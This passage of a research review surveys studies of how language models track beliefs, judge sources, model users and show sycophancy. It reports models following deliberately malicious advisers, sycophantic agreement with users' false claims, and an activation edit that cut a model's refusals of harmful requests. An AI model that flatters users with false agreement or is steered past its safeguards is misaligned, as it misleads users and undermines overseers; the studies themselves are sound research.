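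This is good evidence about a narrow task. The main stories mostly test ignorance, with "unknown" as the answer, rather than false belief. Llama-3-70B behaved similarly on false-belief stories like Noor's, but the researchers could run fewer of the swaps on those stories, and the information lay in different directions of activation space. The researchers also chose the three models because those models did well on the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 31% of the questions correctly when the story said who could see whom. When a story had three characters, none of the three chosen models could consistently handle who saw whom.

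### Choosing between belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a network separates a character's belief from a fact that contradicts it. Their passages state both, for example that Anna believes the cup is blue but in reality it is red. They asked Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". They then searched for small sets of directions in the activations that controlled the answer.

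One set of directions controlled the colour, and copying it from another passage made the model give that passage's colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief worked 87% to 95% as well on questions about reality, and vice versa. This part of the network seems to hold a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

Separate sets of directions for belief and reality, active at the end of the question, determined which colour the model reported. Copying these directions from a passage about a different object in a third colour switched the answer between blue and red every time and never produced the third colour. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2 reduced its correct answers about Anna from 96% to zero, and removing the reality directions reduced its correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%.

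A probe could still classify the colour as a belief or a fact from the colour word alone, with perfect accuracy. If the researchers had stopped at the probe, they might have concluded that the model separates beliefs from facts at the colour word. Both studies suggest that networks do much of this separation when they reach the question, instead of keeping a finished list of everyone's beliefs.

When the prompt was just "The cup is", the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. Models show a similar default with facts about the world. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 models with false claims worded in 19 ways. Attributing the claim to someone else, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London", was one of the least effective ways to change a model's own answer. Models can evidently report what someone believes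 without adopting that belief.

Zhu and colleagues call the all-knowing point of view, which is neither Noor's nor Anna's, the model's own, but their label records only what is true in the story. There is no pitcher outside the story, so a probe that reads "almond milk" shows only that the network has followed the plot. Likewise, the cup is red just because the text says so, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything they found counts as belief. To show that a model has beliefs of its own, researchers would have to separate what a text presents as true from what the model treats as true when it answers for itself. This is hard to do with probes, some of which pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth.

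### When the false belief is the user's

In a conversation, the person with the false belief may be the user, and models have more trouble tracking a user's false belief than a story character's. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these right when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

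Models usually went wrong by correcting a user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they, the user, believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth and won't acknowledge that the user believes it. Zou thinks this matters in fields such as medicine, where good advice depends on understanding what the person believes.

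The models did far better when the belief belonged to someone other than the user. When the belief was false, the newer models averaged 95% on "Mary believes that X", compared with 62.6% on "I believe that X". They could evidently represent a false belief, so something about the user saying "I" led them to answer a different question.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found the same problem in more recent models. It tested ten openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", models did 14 points better on false claims. A model that checks the facts has nothing to correct when someone doubts a false claim,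 because the doubt is reasonable.

Nguyen and Salim use the term "task confusion" for this problem, in which models check whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% consisted mainly of fact-checking. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25% of the time after such reasoning and 76% of the time otherwise. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over the wordings "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

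Most of the errors are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of ability. However, the right answer to every question was yes, so the instruction may have worked partly by making the models more likely to say yes. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a further experiment, in which they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy on the user's false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the improvement. The other nine models improved little or not at all.

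They did not test the leading closed models, which may still have difficulty with longer conversations. The post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a 2026 rerun of a test in which a model reads a whole conversation and identifies, for example, which participants have access to a given piece of information. The models still did worse than the graduate students who provided the human baseline.

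### What a speaker must believe to assert something

Honesty connects what a speaker says to what the speaker believes, as a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore shows. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half of the sentence undermines the first. The sentence no longer seems odd if someone else says the same thing about the speaker, or if the speaker is reading the words aloud.

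Philosophers use the term "norms of assertion" for the conditions that a speaker should meet before stating something as true. Under one proposed norm, the belief norm, people should assert only what they believe. Under another, the justification norm, they should assert only what they have good grounds for. The two norms usually allow the same statements, but *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which they don't. Robin has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and has good evidence that it is safe, but it looks dangerous and she believes it isn't safe. Under the justification norm, she may say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Under the belief norm, she may not say this, but she may say "The skywalk isn't safe", despite her evidence.

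Zheng and colleagues first asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense. The models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. Nearly all of them ranked Moore's sentences where people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says she doesn't believe it. This context raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. The models thus distinguished sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true in her own voice, from performative ones, which speaker and listener both understand are not in her own voice.

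The researchers then described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. In each, the models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences. The researchers compared the ratings with four imaginary speakers:

| Speaker | What she may say | Moore's sentence, with no evidence and no opinion | Moore's sentence about the skywalk | "The skywalk isn't safe" |
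|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Anything true | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-assertive | Anything true, but also false things when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Justification | As the non-assertive speaker, but she asserts only what her evidence supports | No | Yes | No |
| Belief | As the non-assertive speaker, but she asserts only what she believes | No | No | Yes |

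The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief speaker best, with or without reasoning. They predicted that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, whatever the inspectors had found. The K2 models fitted the justification speaker equally well when they reasoned. Only the 7-billion-parameter K2 without reasoning fitted the literal speaker best.

If the models understood Moore's sentence by considering who would say it, they should be able to infer Robin's situation from it using Bayes' rule, as in speaker inference. A model that rates a sentence as one Robin would never say in some situation should rule out that situation when given the sentence, but the models often did not. With reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations their own ratings should have excluded. For example, many models denied that Robin would say Moore's sentence about the skywalk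 in a particular situation, but when given the sentence, they judged that she might well be in that situation.

The models' written reasoning suggests that this mismatch in the ratings may arise because they learned Moore's paradox mostly as a fact about certain sentences. In these tests, the Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. In a sample the researchers analysed in detail, models recited the rule that assertion implies belief or looked for another reading of the sentence. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly say. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the ratings.

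Most of these models apply the belief norm to Robin, which matters because the norm is close to the definition of honesty. But the researchers could check Robin's statements against her beliefs only because they had decided what she believed, and nobody can check the Assistant's statements that way.

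## How a model judges the sources it reads

When a chat model searches the web or reads a discussion at work, it often finds claims that contradict one another. It has to keep track of who believes what, and then decide what to tell the user. People have the same problem when they rely on others for information. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which guard against misinformation.

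Some of these mechanisms assess the speaker, who may lack competence or goodwill. Sperber and colleagues think goodwill is the bigger problem, because speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. A listener could do quite well by trusting everyone's competence, since other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. Other mechanisms assess the content, for instance by checking whether a claim contradicts itself.

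Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. On this view, people are always vigilant at a low level.

Some psychologists disagree and think people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. As they had predicted, participants they distracted during the word FALSE tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

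Vigilance also starts early in children. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds preferred a kind speaker's testimony to a nasty speaker's, but children did not understand until age four that what a liar tells them is false.

We need to find out whether a language model can recognise a bad source when asked, and whether it does so unprompted while doing another task.

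### Discounting advice from an interested speaker

Suppose someone recommends a credit card and earns a bonus if the listener signs up. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how much an ideal listener should discount such advice. They assume that the speaker cares partly about the listener's reward, R_L, and partly about their own, R_S:

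R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

Here a is what the listener does, such as signing up for a particular card, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). The speaker chooses an utterance u by considering what a naive listener would do on hearing it:

P_S(u) ∝ exp{β Σₐ R_joint(a) × π(a | u)}

where π(a | u) is the probability that the naive listener does a after hearing u, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding thing to say. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the advice to the quality of the card:

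P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

In an invented example, one of two cards is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The naive listener always follows advice, and β is 4. A stranger with a benevolence of 0.3 and no bonus recommends the first card 77% of the time if it is better and 23% of the time if it is worse, so the recommendation raises the probability that it is better from 0.50 to 0.77. If the stranger earns a bonus on that card, also worth 1, the two rates become 98% and 83%. Because the stranger would probably recommend the card either way, the recommendation now raises the probability only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.83), or 0.54. For a romantic partner with a benevolence of 0.9, the same bonus lowers the probability only from 0.97 to 0.96.

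Oktar and colleagues compared these predictions with how 626 people in the United States rated recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit-card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner, and earned nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The rational model's predictions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with average ratings, and 0.60 on average with individual participants' ratings. However, a simple rule that subtracts the incentive from the adviser's benevolence explained as much of the variation.

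A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by giving the adviser and listener a common interest, such as an equal split of the bonus in the credit-card story. Larger incentives now made participants trust the advice more, as the rational model predicts. The subtraction rule predicts the opposite, and its predictions correlated negatively with people's ratings in all three stories. People may still use simple rules and switch between them, but they evidently consider whether they share in the speaker's gain.

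### Motives in stories and in advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models the same kind of task. They began with a simpler test, in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. After guessing, the second player either receives the first player's advice or secretly sees the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the observed answer than towards the advice, as people do. But when the models wrote out their reasoning first, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, whereas people moved about 35% of the way.

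Using the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the researchers then asked each language model, in separate conversations, how benevolent the adviser was, how attractive the incentive was and how good the recommended option was. They fed the first two answers into the rational model and checked whether it predicted the third.

| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
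|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The first four models come close to people. Because the rational model uses each language model's own ratings of benevolence and incentive, the middle column measures consistency, and a model that consistently trusted the wrong people could still score well. The comparison with people partly helps detect this problem. The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the large ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when it received the advice itself but −0.141 when it assisted a user who had received it,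 which is the more common situation for a chat model.

The models did much worse on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the same three questions about the channel, the sponsorship deal and the product. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Even with this reminder, longer transcripts generally gave worse results. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for the longest.

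The material may explain part of the drop. All of these channels had sponsors, so their incentives probably differed less than $0 and $1,000 do, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations. The models may also have considered the channels' competence, which the rational model leaves out. No people rated the videos, so we don't know how well people would have done. But the reminder contained no new information about any channel, so its success suggests that the models had not been fully using what they could infer about motives.

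### Recognising the better source without relying on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this gap directly by asking 13 models two separate questions about the same conflict. Two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source's earlier reports proved right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a fresh conversation, which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and asked again. If one source supports A and the other supports B, the influence of the records is

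Δ = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these conflicts, but simple arithmetic gives a rough benchmark. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information. If the better source's record is a fair guide, its answer is 7 times as likely to be correct as the other. Someone who always chose the more likely answer would switch answers at every swap, which would give an influence of 100 points.

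| Model | Identifies the better record | Influence of the records | Influence of independent evidence | Influence of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
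| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All seven models nearly always identified which source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol followed that source every time, while the records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices. The influence of independent evidence, also in percentage points, measures how much a model's choice depended on whether several reports came from separate observations or from a single one. This difference strongly affected GPT-5.4's choices, while the sources' records barely did. The figures depend on the set-up. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.7 points here, but 42.3 in a simpler comparison where two messengers passed on either the same observation or two different ones. Text order, which has no bearing on the truth, affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices far more than the sources' records did.

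A second report of the same observation adds no evidence, but repetition can still sway a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied conflicts between invented sources and found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Qwen3.5-27B was not very susceptible to repetition in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2.0 points, and attributing the same observation to a second speaker changed them by 5.7, while a separate observation changed them by 58.7.

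Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use what they knew. Restating the relevant facts near the end of the prompt raised the influence of the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the influence to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the influence never rose above 0.6 points. All three models answered correctly every time when given a trusted record that settled the question, so a test of accuracy on settled questions would not have shown these differences.

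### Impossible statistics in a work discussion

Often a reader knows nothing about the speaker, such as a track record, and must judge a message by how it is written and whether it makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how six models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1) do this in more than a million trials. Each trial presents a group chat at a company or a health department, in which four sources give different estimates of the same number. In the venture-capital version, a senior partner, a bank, a customer company and an in-house analyst estimate what share of a start-up's customers stay with it. In the other two versions, the sources estimate the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. At the end, someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate.

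Only the analyst's message changes in style. The analyst may give a bare number, or add a sensible description of the method, with or without statistics. In the crucial version, the method is sensible but the statistics are impossible. The analyst claims to have studied 2,400 accounts and found 49% retention, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about four percentage points wide, and an interval 0.06 points wide would need more than ten million accounts. In the remaining versions, the analyst uses technical jargon that doesn't suit the problem.

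To measure how far the model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's number and c is the average of the other three. An SPI of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number. In one trial the others said 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%, and the analyst said 49% with the impossible interval. Sonnet 4.5 settled on a range of 52% to 55%. For 52%, the SPI is (52 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or 0.91, and for 55% it is 0.82. In its reasoning, Sonnet had called the interval suspicious and unrealistically precise, and then given the analyst significant weight anyway. This was more than it usually gave. Its average SPI for a lone analyst with impossible statistics was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for valid ones.

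Across all models and settings, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Jargon added almost no influence, so the models did distinguish a suitable method from an unsuitable one. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time and the analyst with a bare number 7% to 36% of the time. This suggests that the models were not merely drifting towards a precise number.

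The same models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's message by itself. They criticised every message in that test, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific error. Sonnet 4.5's results show why the 74% needs breaking down by setting. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on the estimate, where 25% would mean equal weight.

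| Setting and flaw | Sonnet names the flaw when reviewing | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital: interval too narrow | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Marketing: p-value too small for the experiment | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Public health: correlation too high | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

In the venture-capital setting, giving an impossible interval earned the analyst no more trust from Sonnet than describing the method did. The same was true of Opus 4.5 and almost exactly true of GPT-5.4. These models showed some sensitivity to the flaw, but an impossible number should have lowered their trust in the analyst, and it didn't. In the marketing setting, Sonnet rarely recognised the flaw even in a review, so it had little knowledge to apply. The public-health setting gives the clearest evidence that a model can recognise a flaw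 without using that knowledge. Sonnet nearly always named the flaw in a review, yet in the group chat the impossible correlation helped the analyst slightly more than a valid one did. The impossible correlation had this effect on all six models, although GPT-5.4 had named the flaw in only 20% of its reviews.

The models' written reasoning shows that they seldom applied what they knew. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials in the venture-capital setting and in at most 6% in the other settings. When Sonnet did question the interval, it still endorsed the analyst about half the time.

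Explicit warnings were of limited help. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. Telling the models to verify the statistics lowered Sonnet's average SPI by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley also wrote a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, though in practice nobody could write one without already knowing the errors. They conclude that warnings produce blanket suspicion. That seems right for Sonnet, whose trust in valid statistics also fell sharply under the checklist, but slightly overstated for GPT-5.4, where the checklist lowered the SPI by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased trust in both kinds of statistics.

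Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on Qwen and OLMo, using activations from the end of the prompt. They trained each probe on one setting, tested it on another, and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes for whether the method suited the problem scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while probes for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read only the analyst's message, the probes for possible statistics averaged 0.87 and 0.88. But these averages count a probe as successful even if it ranks the examples backwards, as probes trained on the public-health messages did in the other two settings. The models may therefore represent particular oddities, such as a very small p-value, rather than a general notion of an impossible statistic.

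In another test on Qwen, the researchers corrupted the network's input at the analyst's description and then restored the original activations one layer at a time, to see at which layers the description affected the estimate. The pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The description mattered most when the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, and hardly at all when most of them agreed with the analyst. A lone dissenter who writes like a careful statistician therefore has the most influence when checking would be most useful.

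Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from the training text. Published work that describes its methods well is usually more reliable, and published statistics are nearly always possible, so training rewards learning the style far more than checking the numbers. The explanation fits Joshi and colleagues' idea that models recognise truthful writers by shared features such as a formal tone. An unreliable writer can therefore gain a model's trust by copying the style. This differs from giving way to user pressure, because nobody in the chat asks the assistant to agree with the analyst.

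### Bad advice in a puzzle game

In a game, researchers can see whether following advice led to a win or a loss. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. One language model played, and another, which had the solution, advised it. Some advisers had instructions to help and others to make the player fail. The researchers measured the player's vigilance as

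(good advice followed + bad advice ignored − good advice ignored − bad advice followed) / informative games

A game is not informative if the player reached the outcome the adviser wanted and would have reached it alone. A player who always obeyed or always ignored the adviser would gain on one kind of advice and lose on the other.

Of the five models, GPT-5 solved every puzzle when playing alone, Grok 4 Fast succeeded in 98% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28%. Skill at the game, vigilance towards advice and success at persuading other players did not go together. A model could play well and still follow advice that made it fail, even when the researchers had told it that the adviser might be deceptive. Players used more reasoning tokens on malicious advice than on helpful advice, even in games where they went on to follow it.

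In later experiments, Robinson and colleagues tested six newer models on more realistic tasks (web navigation, online shopping and merging code). They asked the models to rate the situation the advice would lead to, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. The models could tell the two apart, but often followed the malicious advice anyway. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, and suggest that training models to satisfy users may have encouraged it.

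They then built a system that evaluates advice separately from acting on it. In one conversation, the model extracts the action that the adviser recommends. In a second, it rates where that action would lead, without seeing the adviser's arguments. In a third, it chooses an action of its own without any advice. The system treats the rating v as evidence about the adviser. It takes (1 + v) / 2 as the likelihood of a helpful adviser, uses Bayes' rule to compute a new probability that the adviser is helpful, and moves its trust, λ, part of the way there:

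λ_new = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P(helpful | v) − λ)

Trust (λ) starts at 0.5. After advice with a rating of −0.47 it falls to about 0.44, and after advice with a rating of 0.54 it rises to about 0.57. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the system follows the advice only when λ is greater than an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone (τ).

This raised success under malicious advice by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. But as with the warnings in the group chats, the models also lost some of the benefit of good advice. Success under helpful advice fell by 17 points with the system and 16 with the warning. The system's drop follows from the formula, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time on its own will reject even good advice until λ has risen from 0.5 to above 0.8.

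### How far the comparison with people goes

Large models judge sources most like people do in short stories where the speaker's motives are plain. Like people, they also tend to trust work that looks rigorous. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations more convincing. They add that people stop being impressed by precision once they can see that it is impossible, but the models mostly did not. However, no people took part in their group chats, and a busy reader might well miss an impossibly high correlation.

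The resemblance is weaker for the constant vigilance that Sperber and colleagues illustrate with a crowded street. Models often assessed a source well when asked directly, but then made little use of that assessment in their main task. GPT-6 Sol responded perfectly to track records, so this failure is not inevitable in language models, although a stated record is easier to use than a hidden flaw in a statistic.

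### When poor vigilance becomes dishonesty

A model that believes a fabricated statistic and repeats it makes an honest error, like the model that names the previous World Cup winners. The error satisfies the belief norm of assertion but breaks the justification norm. Most failures of vigilance are errors of this kind, and they mainly reduce accuracy.

A model's honesty comes into question when it flags a claim as doubtful and then presents it as sound. Sonnet's estimate of 52% to 55% comes close to this, but it isn't necessarily dishonest, because a person might distrust the analyst's interval and still think the analyst had done the most careful work. Answering 53% and adding that the interval can't be right would express that view honestly. Giving 53% as the result of a solid analysis, without mentioning the doubt, would mislead the user about what the model had concluded. Pradhan and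 Goley classified the models' reasoning, so their figures don't show how often the final answer left out the doubt. In the many trials where the reasoning contained no doubts about the statistics, there is no sign that the answer contradicted what the model believed.

A model's vigilance may also affect how honest other writers are. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners might catch them if they didn't. If assistants do more of the reading and trust an invented confidence interval nearly as much as a real one, writers will have less reason not to invent one.

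## How a model's picture of the user changes its answers

A chat model can infer a user's traits from what they write. For example, someone who asks how to repay a student loan is probably young and has probably been to university. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot with a panel that showed the model's internal picture of the user, including age, gender and education. One version also let users change that picture. In a user study, the picture of male users grew steadily more accurate as they chatted, but the picture of female users improved little, and the system often got their gender and education wrong.

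*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined how long such information lasts when users state it at the start of a conversation. Probes on Llama recovered every trait with over 90% accuracy throughout, but accuracy for age in OLMo had dropped to 67% by the end.

Probes trained on such introductions may not work on ordinary conversations, in which people rarely introduce themselves. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes of this kind had average F1 scores across categories of 0.98 to 0.99 on new introductions but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural chats. The label for each natural chat was the model's own answer when asked about the user, so the natural-chat scores measure how well the probes match the model's picture of the user, not the real person.

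Holmov and colleagues developed a method that both reads this picture and changes it. They used two frozen copies of a model. The first copy reads a conversation, and the second sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their income or intentions. A small trained component carries information between them:

v = A h₁, h₂′ = h₂ + B v

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two copies, A compresses the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, and B writes those numbers into the second copy. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers as the model does after reading the conversation. To make Llama-3.1-8B treat a man as a woman, for example, the researchers added the average v for women minus the average v for men. Edits like this changed 78% of its answers about the targeted trait, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. They also changed 37%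 of its answers about other traits, so they were not very precise.

The edits could also change answers that weren't about the user, such as who the main character of a story was or which film the model recommended. When the researchers shifted the user's apparent intent from hostile to benign, Llama's refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. However, the direction for intent was almost the same as those for friendliness, trust in AI and tolerance of errors, and much of the training data consisted of attempts to get around safety rules. The direction may therefore represent a general sense that a conversation is harmful rather than a judgment about the user.

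### Three reasons to agree with the user

Sycophancy is giving the answer that the user seems to believe. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, such as calling the user brilliant. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral question. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise uses only facts that a model judges correctly, because agreement on other facts may come from missing knowledge.

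*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats some of this agreement as lying. The researchers asked a model science and maths questions with no context, then asked them again as a user who had, say, a PhD in mathematics and believed a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model can be right to change its answer when an expert disagrees. Suppose a model gives its own answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1, and experts choose correctly 90% of the time, with their errors spread evenly. If an expert picks another option, that option's probability rises to 0.75, and the model should switch. If the model had given its own answer 0.99 and split the rest evenly, the expert's option would rise only to 0.08. We can't call a changed answer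 a lie without knowing roughly how confident the model was and how reliable the user is.

There are at least three explanations for a switch. The model may have changed its mind for a good reason. It may be voicing the user's view while still representing it as false. Or it may have adopted the view without good reason, in which case it would go on using it for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation it would start afresh, because chatting doesn't change its weights. The explanations predict different results:

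| Explanation | Does the evidence justify the switch? | Does the model still switch if the user can't see the answer? | Does the network still represent the claim as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified change of mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voicing the user's view | No | Not if the aim is approval | Yes |
| Adopting the user's view | No | Yes | No |

### When the user can't see the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence in which the user or another source endorsed a wrong option. The models followed experts and textbooks far more often than they followed the user, and followed the user more often than an unnamed third party. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of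 accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that abandoned the correct answer mostly chose the source's.

The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, since they were able to use the difference in a separate task where points depended on who received the reply.

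This is the best evidence here against the idea that models knowingly say false things to win approval. But both versions of the prompt said that only factual accuracy counted towards the score, which removed much of the reason to please the user even when the user was watching. Training on human approval could also have given models a habit of agreeing even when no one is watching.

Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist suggestions from more credible sources. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

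Shapira and colleagues found part of the reason in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much removing each weight w would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, using

Δℓ ≈ −w ∂ℓ/∂w

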